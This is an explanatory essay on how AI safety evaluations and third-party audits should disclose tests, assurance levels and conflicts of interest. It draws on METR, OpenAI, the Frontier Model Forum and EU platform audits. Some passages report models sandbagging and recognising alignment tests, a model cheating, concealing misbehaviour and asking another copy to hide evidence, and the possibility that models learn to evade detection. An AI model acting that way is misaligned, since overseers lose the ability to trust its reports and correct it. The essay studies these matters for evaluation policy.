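The playbook also shows how much a result can depend on resources. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. An accurate score at 10 million tokens would therefore have understated what an attacker with more money could do. OpenAI wants assessors to describe such a score as performance under a particular budget, and to say when it is only a lower bound.

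A model's "harness" can matter as much. This is the software that lets the model use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. A model may finish a long task in one harness but never in a simpler one. Assessors who want to compare two models may reasonably give both the same harness, but those who want to know the most a model can do need the strongest harness they can build. A score from a shared harness can therefore be good evidence of how two models compare but poor evidence of the most either can do.

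OpenAI recommends that assessors disclose six things, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim that the evaluation is meant to support
- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its settings, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget of time, tokens, money and attempts
- the methods used to draw out the model's performance
- the checks on whether the result is valid.

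The validity checks cover cheating, refusals, flawed tasks, earlier exposure to the answers and deliberate underperformance. For example, Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it thought that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52 percent of the samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. This makes its good behaviour weaker evidence, and readers would miss that caveat if the report said only "passed".

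OpenAI has a stake in how outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. It also wants to influence future rules. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* repeats much of OpenAI's disclosure list and describes the company helping to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards and existing frameworks into practical assessment criteria. These interests don't make the list wrong, and an assessor who follows the list will disclose whether it used OpenAI's preferred harness.

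The Canadian institute says evaluators should "maximize transparency" by default. At a minimum, it wants them to state the purpose of the measurement and the contexts it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation (including statistical uncertainty), and any potential conflicts of interest. The description of the method should include details such as the instructions given to human graders and how far people checked any automated scoring.

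OpenAI's six items do not include conflicts of interest, and METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why they should. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. Without these disclosures, a reader might assume that METR alone decided what to include.

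The Canadian institute and OpenAI both support full descriptions of the evaluations that an assessor reports, though they would let assessors withhold dangerous details. Neither asks for a list of every test. The argument for such a list rests more on the risk of selective reporting.

### What the platform audits have shown

The DSA audits are the closest precedent for public, itemised reports on a technology company's safety duties. Auditors must give reasonable assurance on each duty, with a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They must also state their criteria, justify their sample sizes, attach the documentation and results of their tests, and describe what each team member did. The companies publish the reports but may redact sensitive information.

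Under the EU's rule, a single negative conclusion makes the whole audit opinion negative. Zornetta examined the first 19 audit reports, which came out in late 2024. For Google Play, she counted 58 findings of compliance, five of partial compliance and one of non-compliance. Booking.com had 33 findings of compliance and 17 of non-compliance, and its auditor could not reach a conclusion on another 30 duties. Both companies get the same overall opinion, but the itemised conclusions show how different their records are.

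Outsiders also learned things the platforms had not volunteered. Zalando's auditor applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those in its public transparency report. YouTube missed its own four-day target for 14 percent of the statements it sent to the Commission's database. X declined to hold a live discussion about its moderators' qualifications and language skills. Holznagel particularly valued the platforms' internal benchmarks. Facebook, for instance, defines "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user in the relevant area for 24 hours, a policy he considers surprisingly lenient.

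Still, Holznagel found the reports repetitive and not very ambitious, even though they ran to hundreds of pages. EY wrote that it had checked whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting "a submission" and seeing that a confirmation went out automatically. It didn't say whether it had tried different devices, inputs or routes through the site. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also raised what Holznagel calls a white flag by stating in several reports that they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, including those that recommend content to users.

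Zornetta adds that most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents and that differences in the periods covered made comparing platforms "virtually impossible". That may be too strong. KPMG, which carries out some of the audits, compared the 2025 reports on 21 platforms and two search engines and found that duties on content moderation drew the most negative opinions. The reports can therefore show which duties companies struggle with, even if they are poor evidence of which platform is safest.

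Few members of the public are likely to read the reports themselves. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the latest DSA documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet, Tech Policy Press, has built a library of the reports that people can search through an AI assistant, although it matches exact words and can miss passages that use different ones. Scott and Jahangir also use the reports to follow disputes, such as one between Pornhub and its auditor, FTI. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this reasoning and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year.

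A full list can therefore help people who never read it, as long as someone with the right skills does. The DSA audits also show the limits of disclosure. EY disclosed which duties it skipped, but it still skipped them. Pornhub again refused to adopt site-wide age verification even though FTI had found it non-compliant the year before. Critics got evidence for their complaints from the published audits, but it is up to regulators to act on those complaints.

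### Whether lists reward quantity

The length of the DSA reports supports a common objection to listing every test, which is that it gives assessors a reason to run many quick ones. Readers who don't know the field may judge an assessment by its number of tests, so three hundred automated prompts, each counted as a separate test, might look more impressive than a month of work by two biologists.

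Supporters reply that the assessor can list results, coverage and limits as well as names. For the biologists who made 4,000 attempts, the entry might read:

> In Test 4, biologists tried to get round the safeguards. We planned 5,000 attempts but completed only 4,000 because one biologist withdrew. Three attempts succeeded. All attempts were in English, lasted at most 20 messages and used the version of the model released on May 6. We did not test retrained copies.

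A reader could use this entry to calculate the uncertainty, notice the missing languages and ask why nobody replaced the biologist, regardless of how many other tests the report lists. Some auditors already provide this sort of detail. Holznagel credits FTI with using specific readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in clear language, and with disclosing the benchmark, which lets readers challenge it if they think it is too low.

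Detailed entries reduce this problem but don't remove it. The Canadian institute expects reporting templates to become more common, but warns in the AAIMES Network post that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming. An assessor could list only harmless limitations, or describe a trivial test at great length. A list also gives every test an entry, even when the conclusion depends mostly on two of them. The assessor can explain which tests mattered most and why, but that means interpreting the evidence for the reader.

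### Findings without an overall conclusion

Under a stricter version of full listing, the public report would give findings but no overall conclusion, like an agreed-upon procedures report. There are no agreed criteria for calling a frontier model "safe", so an assessor that gives a verdict may present its own values, or the developer's, as though they were a measurement.

The DSA audits give this argument some support. Under its agreement with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. EY used the text of the law as its criteria, along with Meta's definitions where they existed. Holznagel objects that an auditor who works this way risks testing whether a company complies with its own reading of the law. In that case, a reader learns more from Facebook's threshold of seven violations a year than from a statement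 that Facebook complied.

Holznagel still wants auditors to give opinions, but he wants them to interpret the vague duties themselves and explain their interpretations. Auditors would sometimes disagree, as courts do, and he sees this as useful because it could help companies, regulators and critics work out what the law requires.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a report containing only findings would leave much of the reasoning to its readers. Readers could draw very different conclusions from time horizons of 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours. METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, neither of which would appear in a list of METR's own tests.

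The findings about the model's behaviour are even easier to misread. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. Most people would take a list of such incidents as bad news. METR could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to avoid detection, but readers who saw only a list of findings would think that model was an improvement.

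A report that gives only findings avoids implying that agreed criteria exist, but it leaves the hardest inference to the readers least equipped to make it. Assessors can still draw some conclusions without such criteria. METR, for example, did not need a general definition of "safe" to judge whether the model had crossed a particular threshold. Other specialists may reject METR's reasoning about the incidents, but they can argue with it because METR published its interpretation along with the findings.

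## The case for publishing a conclusion and restricting the test list

Most people who rely on a safety report can't tell whether the tests were good enough. Supporters of a shorter public report want the assessor to make that judgment for these readers, state how much assurance it is giving, and take responsibility for the conclusion. The public would get the conclusion and a description of what the assessor examined, while regulators, boards, insurers and expert reviewers could still get the full record of tests.

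Brundage and colleagues make the most detailed case for this approach in frontier AI. They say that outsiders cannot judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that "public transparency alone cannot close this gap." They think developers should publish more than they do now, but expect that readers would still lack the confidential evidence and the expertise to interpret it.

### Why an expert should judge the tests

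Suppose a report lists 50 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and the model solves 31. To interpret that score, a reader needs to know whether the exercises measure real hacking ability or only skill at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the questions for an expert reviewing a developer's methods. The expert would also ask whether the exercises are so easy that every model solves them, or so hard that a dangerous model could fail them.

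Accurate individual results can also add up to the wrong picture, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. In one of their examples, a developer protects its public product well but poorly guards the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The product's safeguards might pass every test, yet a thief could copy the weights and run the model without them. In another, the assessor examines the flagship product while the developer's staff use a riskier internal model. An expert reading a full list of tests might notice that nobody had tested the internal model, but most readers wouldn't, and even the expert would need to know how the company works to judge how much the gap mattered.

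An assessor who gives a conclusion also takes on more responsibility than one who only lists findings, because they are vouching for the choice of tests as well as the results. Brundage and colleagues want a lead assessor to take responsibility for the whole job, including subcontractors' work. They also suggest requiring the lead assessor's signature, a practice they say has improved results in financial auditing.

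Confidentiality may also let the assessor see more. To check a safety claim, an assessor may need unreleased models, incident reports and minutes of the meetings where the company decided to launch. A developer that expects all of this to be published has a reason to refuse access. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes how an assessor could attest to the quality of the questions in a developer's private benchmark without publishing them. The assessor could rate the benchmark with BenchRisk, a tool from AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing.

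### What a stated level lets readers compare

A hospital choosing between two models might get one report listing 60 tests and another listing 200, and would have to hire its own experts to compare them. If both reports stated a level of assurance from a common scale, the hospital could write a minimum level into its contract. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments do the same when they buy AI services for health or defence. They point to cloud computing, where standardised assurance reports (SOC 3 is the version for general readers) spared customers from investigating every provider themselves.

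Insurers could use levels too. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, Brundage predicts that insurers may demand independent evaluations before they cover businesses that depend heavily on AI. An insurer has the money to hire experts and a reason to read the detailed report, so it might want both the level and the restricted test list.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

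Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A level describes how confident the assessor is in its conclusion and is not a safety rating. An assessor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor. At each higher level, the assessor takes fewer of the developer's statements on trust and usually examines more of the company.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", the assessor spends a few weeks on one system. The assessor sends requests to several versions of the model, reads the model's written reasoning, can switch the safety filters on and off, gets a small amount of confidential information about the system, and interviews key staff. The assessor could discover that the model gives dangerous help under standard tests, or that the company's documents contradict its stated policies, but could easily miss a capability that takes unusual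 skill to draw out. The assessor also relies largely on what the developer says, including about whether other systems exist, so readers have to as well. The conclusion soon goes out of date.

AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months. The assessor gets more technical data from the model, samples of logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, and the safety case (the developer's structured argument that the system is safe enough). It interviews staff in several departments about how they make decisions in practice. It also repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the system it examined is the one customers use. These checks should expose carelessness, selective use of favourable results, and rules that staff ignore. The conclusion holds only if the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the assessor.

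At AAL-3, "high assurance", the lead assessor stays for years and may examine anything in the company. It has full access to the inner workings of every model, monitors the models continuously, and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. It also accounts for the company's computing power, so it should be able to detect any large undisclosed training run. A reader still has to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one of the several assessors is honest and competent.

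An AAL-4 assessor, who gives "very high assurance", assumes that the developer may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams inspect buildings without notice, check logs designed to reveal tampering, and take hardware apart. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. AAL-4 is intended for uses such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Its conclusion could still be wrong if someone had compromised the hardware before it arrived or found an unforeseen method of evasion.

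| Level | Estimated cost | When the authors thought it possible, as of January 2026 | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, in early pilots | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | The assessor reproduced the developer's capability tests, and the developer followed its release procedure |
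| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | The developer has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | The developer kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it |

The authors call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on large investments starting soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

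Unlike the accounting levels, an AAL combines confidence with breadth. An accountant can give reasonable assurance on a single factory's emissions, whereas an AAL-3 assessor must be able to look across the whole company. This makes it harder for a developer to earn a high level for a trivial claim. But the authors describe the levels as preliminary sketches that still need a more rigorous specification. Until they have one, two assessors could both claim AAL-2 after doing quite different amounts of work, and the hospital's comparison would be unreliable.

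### What the public would see

Brundage and colleagues propose a full report that gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning and the recommendations, in enough detail for another assessor with the same access to repeat the key steps. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would receive this version. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get at least a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, which the developer could publish with the assessor's attestation that it is fair.

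The public minimum does not include the reasoning behind a conclusion. If METR had published only the minimum about GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would have learned its conclusion about self-improvement, but they might not have learned that METR distrusted its own time-horizon estimates.

Illinois will go beyond this minimum by requiring developers to publish a redacted copy of the whole report as well as a summary. But the copy they must send to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general is also redacted, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The developer keeps the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Regulators therefore won't automatically receive the extra detail that supporters of restricted lists want them to have.

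### The developers' version of the argument

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also wants to give different readers different amounts of detail. In 2024, its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommended a "nuanced approach" to transparency. The Forum accepts that publishing data and methods makes an evaluation easier to reproduce and check, and that too much secrecy can make it harder to agree on which safeguards are necessary. But it also sees a risk that publication will spread dangerous information and spoil the test for future models. It therefore proposes publishing some of the test prompts and hiding the rest. Outside experts can then judge the published prompts, though they have to trust that the hidden ones are similar.

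The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out a more detailed scheme for biology, which divides the information from an evaluation among three groups of readers. The public would generally see the research question, an outline of the methods, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a benchmark, a public report should also include one sample question, with any hazardous details removed. Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers, would also see the in-depth methods and the full account of how someone might cause harm. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets would go only to those who need them to guard against the risk. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it won't do harm.

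Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted the methods used to draw out a model's best performance to be public, but there was no consensus on how much to publish. The Forum suggests that assessors might publish the number of hours they spent, or general descriptions such as "tool use". Without at least that much, readers can't tell whether a model did poorly because it lacks the capability or because the assessors made a weak attempt to draw it out.

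Some experts also want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. The details are less likely to help an attacker if the claim is true, and outsiders have more reason to check them.

The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies under assessment, and its reasons for secrecy include protecting proprietary information as well as preventing harm. Its report on third-party assessments recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", while Brundage and colleagues want them to have access comparable to that of trusted internal engineers. Readers who can't see the tests depend on the assessor having seen a great deal, so they have much less reason to accept the conclusion if the developer restricts both the public report and the assessor's access.

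### Whether a level can be trusted

Critics worry that an assurance level can hide a narrow scope. An assessor might give AAL-2 assurance on a developer's information security without looking at biological weapons at all, and a buyer who saw only "AAL-2" on a website might not notice. Brundage and colleagues would require a scope statement that lists the risks examined, the exclusions and the reasons for them, including any refusal of access. This would reveal that biological weapons were not examined, but readers could still miss smaller gaps. For example, a statement that covers "misuse of biology" might omit that testers made all their attempts in English. The scope statement would therefore have to include the main limits of the tests, which would make it more like a test list.

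The published conclusion would also need an expiry condition, because a developer can replace a filter or give the model a new tool the day after the assessment ends. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to name the version and settings it covers, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when something important changes.

A more basic difficulty is that readers who can't check the tests have to trust the assessor, and no licensing body yet vouches for the independence or competence of frontier AI assessors. California has taken a first step with SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 1, 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. McNerney's office says the scheme is voluntary. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No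 pressure* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom has also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

Supporters reply that specialists can inspect assessors on the public's behalf. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to fine assessors and withdraw their accreditation. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access, and measure how often assessors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That would be a better check than most readers could make from a published list. But inspection has limits, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with conflicts of interest after the reforms that followed Enron's collapse.

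For now, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analyses of audit quality. These would assess whether a report describes its methods in enough detail for someone with similar access to reproduce the work. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. Both ideas require assessors to show their work to outsiders, so the case for restricting the test list is weaker today than it would be with a working inspectorate.

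Assessors may also have a financial incentive to please developers. Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. The comparison is imperfect because an AAL rates the audit, not the product, but a developer could still look for an assessor likely to reach a favourable conclusion. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

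Illinois will forbid developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and from tying payment to the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An assessor could still soften its findings in the hope of being hired again. Accounting rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An assessor whose only income was equal fees from six frontier developers would get about 17 percent from each, so Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit, at least while the market is so small.

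Readers who know who funded a report at least know where to be suspicious. METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free, according to the item on Senator McNerney's website. A reader who knows this can look harder at how METR treated OpenAI, but can't tell from the figure alone whether the credits had any effect. AVERI discloses that its funders include employees of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of AVERI's money.

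Pooled funding would do more than disclosure. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund to pay evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter urging developers to give several groups of evaluators the same access as the developers' own safety staff. A developer would then have to win over every group to get a clean result.

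A developer can bargain over a test plan too, but a single conclusion gives it one obvious thing to bargain over.

### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters of full listing and supporters of restricted lists agree that the public should know the scope and the main limitations, and that some details are too dangerous to publish.

The two sides disagree about whether ordinary readers gain anything from a published test list. Those who favour restriction expect the list to confuse people, or a long one to be mistaken for thorough work. Supporters of publication expect journalists, researchers and rival assessors to read the list and pass on what they find, as critics of the platform audits did. Experiments can show how a description of the procedures changes a reader's confidence, but they are less able to show what a persistent critic might uncover over several months.

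Restricting the list also makes sense only if readers understand the assurance level that replaces it. If buyers read AAL-1 as a pass mark for safety, the short report will mislead the people it was meant to help. Accountants have used limited and reasonable assurance long enough for researchers to test whether readers can tell the two levels apart.

The remaining dispute is whether assessors and developers have good reasons for withholding details. Danger is a strong reason to withhold a biology test's questions and answers, but usually a weak reason to hide that the test took place. Publishing the number of tests planned, completed and failed would expose selective reporting without revealing any questions. Supporters of restriction who object even to publishing those numbers have to argue that readers would misunderstand them, or that an inspector will catch any selective reporting without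 them.

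## How descriptions of procedures change readers' confidence

People who want to restrict test lists expect ordinary readers to misread them. They think that readers can't tell strong work from weak work by its description, and that a longer description makes readers more confident whether or not the work deserves it.

Readers might fail to tell strong work from weak, or they might trust the same work more because its description is longer. Evidence of one error is not evidence of the other. For example, suppose three biologists attacked a model's safeguards against biological weapons for a month for one report, while for another, an assessor pasted 200 stock questions into the model and counted the refusals. Readers who trust both reports equally have made the first error. If the second assessor stretches its account from one page to six and readers trust it more, they have made the second.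 A reader who skips the descriptions can't compare the work, but can't be misled by the padding either.

### Whether readers can tell strong work from weak

The IAASB's rule that limited-assurance reports must summarise the work depends on readers being able to judge from the summary how much assurance a report provides. *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney, 2020) tested whether they can. According to the 2018 working paper behind the article, *Can Customized Procedure Descriptions Communicate Information Credibility?*, the IAASB accepts that expert assessors can't quantify the limited assurance they have obtained, yet presumes that readers can use a description of the procedures to place a report somewhere between "inconsequential" and high assurance. The working paper says that the IAASB cited no research to support this presumption.

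Their experiment used an assurance report on a company's greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers varied three features of the report and measured readers' confidence:

- whether the description of the work included, or explicitly excluded, a procedure considered essential for reasonable assurance
- whether the conclusion took the positive form ("the figures are fairly stated") or the negative form ("nothing has come to our attention")
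- whether the report called the engagement reasonable or limited assurance.

When an assessor checks a factory's reported emissions, testing the fuel meters might be an essential procedure. An assessor who skips that test relies on the company's own readings, so a reader who understood the work would trust the figures less.

Whether the assessor had performed the essential procedure made no significant difference to readers' confidence, even when the report stated outright that the assessor had not. Readers were more confident when the conclusion was worded positively, and more confident still when the report carried the reasonable-assurance label. Vera-Muñoz and colleagues call this an "assurance communication gap".

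In the experiment, readers responded to the label and the wording of the conclusion, which limited-assurance reports share, but showed no significant response to the description of procedures, which would differ between reports. This is awkward for the IAASB, which relies on the description to distinguish one such report from another.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an effect. An experiment with 40 readers in each group, for instance, has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation. But the same experiment did detect effects of the label and the wording, so any effect of the procedure was probably smaller. For the IAASB's purposes, the effect should have been large, because an assessor could not properly omit the procedure at the higher level of assurance.

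The report that included the essential procedure didn't significantly raise readers' confidence, although it should have if readers gave credit for every extra procedure. Readers who took little notice of the description would produce the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that long descriptions mislead people.

This experiment comes closer to an AI assurance report than the others on this subject. An assessor gives a conclusion on something other than financial accounts, using procedures it chose for the job, and readers have to judge from the description whether the work was enough. There is little reason to think they would find this easier with AI. Many people can see why it matters whether someone checked a fuel meter, but fewer would know that not testing retrained copies of a model is a serious gap if anyone can download the model, and a smaller one if it never leaves the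 developer's servers.

Specialists may do much better. Holznagel could tell from EY's description alone that one of its checks on Facebook was thin. But he was reading as a critic with time to spare, and he knew what a proper test would involve. The experiment supports only the conclusion that an assessor can't count on general readers to lower their confidence when a report names a missing procedure. The assessor would have to explain what the omission means, for example that "because we did not test retrained copies, our conclusion does not cover anyone who can modify the model."

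### Whether a longer account raises confidence by itself

An experiment can show that length misleads people only if it includes cases in which the extra words add nothing useful. If the researchers also know the right answer, they can check whether the extra confidence was justified.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) met both conditions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited 301 participants online in the United States, showed each of them 40 questions with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, and others got trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. These models are several generations old, but that matters little because the experiment measured the readers' judgments.

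In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people saw three kinds of explanation. The shortest gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence, and had a median of nine words. The short explanations added a brief reason and had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model. The long ones had medians of 64 to 115 words. The researchers also varied the stated confidence between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure".

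People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The comparison between long and short explanations had a Bayes factor of 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length had an effect as if it had none. The Bayes factor for short explanations versus none was over 100.

Long explanations did not help people spot wrong answers. The measure was the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, with a Bayes factor of about four in favour of no difference. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue.

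Participants couldn't easily have checked the answers themselves. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right in 39 percent of those cases. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

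Most readers of an AI safety report can't check its technical claims either. But in this experiment the model's text supported its own answer, whereas an assessor describes its work on someone else's claim. The texts were also short. Lengthening them from nine words to about 100 raised confidence, but we can't infer from this how confidence changes between page 20 and page 200 of a report, by which point many readers will have stopped reading.

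The participants' confidence did rise with the certainty the model stated, from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An assessor who writes "this test is weak evidence, because the model may have recognised it" may therefore help readers more than one who adds another page on how the test worked.

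#### Padding an expert's assessment

Length can sway experts as well as lay readers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested this in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference where other researchers review each paper before it is accepted. The team took ten reviews and padded a copy of each by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without changing the content.

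The team then asked 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference, or supervised reviews of them, to rate one review each. Each person saw either the original or the padded version and did not know that the trial was about length. On a seven-point scale, the padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on average. The effect was 0.58 points among reviewers and 0.39 among the senior people who supervised them, but the senior group had only 124 people, so the gap between the two groups could be chance.

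The raters also scored separate qualities on a five-point scale. The largest increase, 0.83 points, was for the statement "The review covers all the required aspects," although the padded reviews covered the same aspects as the originals. Ratings of how well the review supported its judgments rose by 0.31 points.

A peer review is a fairly good proxy for an assurance report because in both, an outsider examines someone else's technical work, describes what they found and reaches a judgment, and the reader has to decide how good the examination was. Critics of test lists fear most that readers will overestimate how much was tested. For example, a reader who sees the same jailbreak test described under "misuse", "biology" and "safeguards" may think that the assessor ran three different tests.

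However, the trial measured how people rated the review but did not measure whether they changed their minds about the paper under review. A reader might think a padded assurance report is more thorough without trusting the model any more.

In the wider study, a review's recommendation influenced ratings more than its length did. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending rejection of their own papers 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, on the same seven-point scale and after adjusting for length and quality. A developer choosing between assessors is in much the same position as those authors, so its opinion of an assessor's work may depend more on the verdict than on the testing.

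#### When length is a fair cue

Longer reports may often be better. *On the peer review reports* (2023) covers reviews from Publons, where researchers record their peer reviews. Papers with longer reviews were later cited more. The study uses word count as a rough measure of the changes reviewers asked for, and suggests that those changes improved the papers. It also notes that the reviews on Publons may not be typical, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

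A month of work usually leaves more to write about than a day of work, so it is reasonable for readers to give a report's length some weight. But length stops being a useful cue when writers know that readers rely on it, because padding a report takes much less work than testing, and assessors competing for clients have a reason to pad. Readers would be safer with a measure that is harder to inflate, such as the hours that named specialists spent trying to break the safeguards.

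#### Detailed accounts of audit procedures

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effect of Expanded Audit Report Disclosures on Users' Confidence*, Kipp (2017) directly tested the effect of describing audit procedures. He recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as stand-ins for nonprofessional investors. They read audit reports with a paragraph on a critical audit matter. Kipp varied whether the paragraph described the difficult judgment in detail or in generic terms, and separately varied the description of the auditor's procedures for addressing it in the same way. This produced four groups, and a fifth served as a control.

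Participants thought the audit was higher quality when the procedures were described in more detail. A more detailed description of the difficulty also made them more confident that the accounts were accurate and reliable.

Kipp varied how fully the report described the procedures, whereas Vera-Muñoz and colleagues varied whether an important one was included. This may explain why an essential procedure made no significant difference in the emissions experiment, despite Kipp's result. Readers may take specific wording as a sign of care without knowing which procedures matter. If so, an assessor could gain more trust by describing a minor test vividly than by adding a major one, though no experiment has shown this by varying both.

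Kipp's result also doesn't show that the higher ratings were unjustified. Unlike the quiz questions, the imaginary audits had no true quality against which to check the readers' opinions. And a specific description can be better evidence of work than a vague one. "We evaluated management's assumptions" could describe almost any amount of work, but "We compared the last five sales forecasts with actual sales and found that they were 8 percent too high on average" is hard to write without having done the comparison.

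#### The news box that explained the process

Journalists have tried describing their procedures to win back readers' trust. The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin tested a box that accompanied a news story and explained why the newsroom had covered it, how reporters had worked on it and what they had done to be fair. Some people saw the story with the box and others saw it without.

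The most favourable result came from a test of more than 550 readers of two real newspapers, *USA Today* and *The Tennessean*. According to Nieman Lab's *Want to build trust with readers?* (2019), people who saw the box rated the newspaper higher on 11 of 12 attributes, including accuracy and fairness. The exception was whether the paper had an agenda.

Other tests did not reproduce the effect. An early account of a test on a mock news site reported that the box made the outlet seem more reliable, but in the researchers' final analysis of 753 participants, it did not improve credibility. The Center then tested a less prominent box with 321 readers of three McClatchy newspapers and found no effect wherever it put the box on the page. Nieman Lab (2020) reported that the newspapers could then experiment with page design to find the best placement.

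People may have missed the box. In a related test of a different box, which pointed readers to a story from the opposing political side, nearly half of those who saw the page did not remember the box.

The news experiments resemble an AI developer's account of its own testing more than an outside assessor's report, because the newsrooms were describing their own work. The experiments also measured trust in the newspaper but could not show whether more trust was deserved. Their lesson about attention applies more easily to assurance reports. A list of procedures in an appendix will have little effect, good or bad, on readers who never open it, but a short account next to the conclusion could have a large effect.

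### When more detail lowers confidence

Several experiments have found that adding paragraphs about critical audit matters to an audit report can lower readers' confidence.

Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014), in *Do critical audit matter paragraphs in the audit report change nonprofessional investors' decision to invest?*, gave audit reports to business school graduates who pick their own shares and analyse company accounts. One group read a standard report. Another read a report with a paragraph on the difficulty of auditing estimates of fair value, the price an asset would sell for. A third group read the same information in the company's footnotes.

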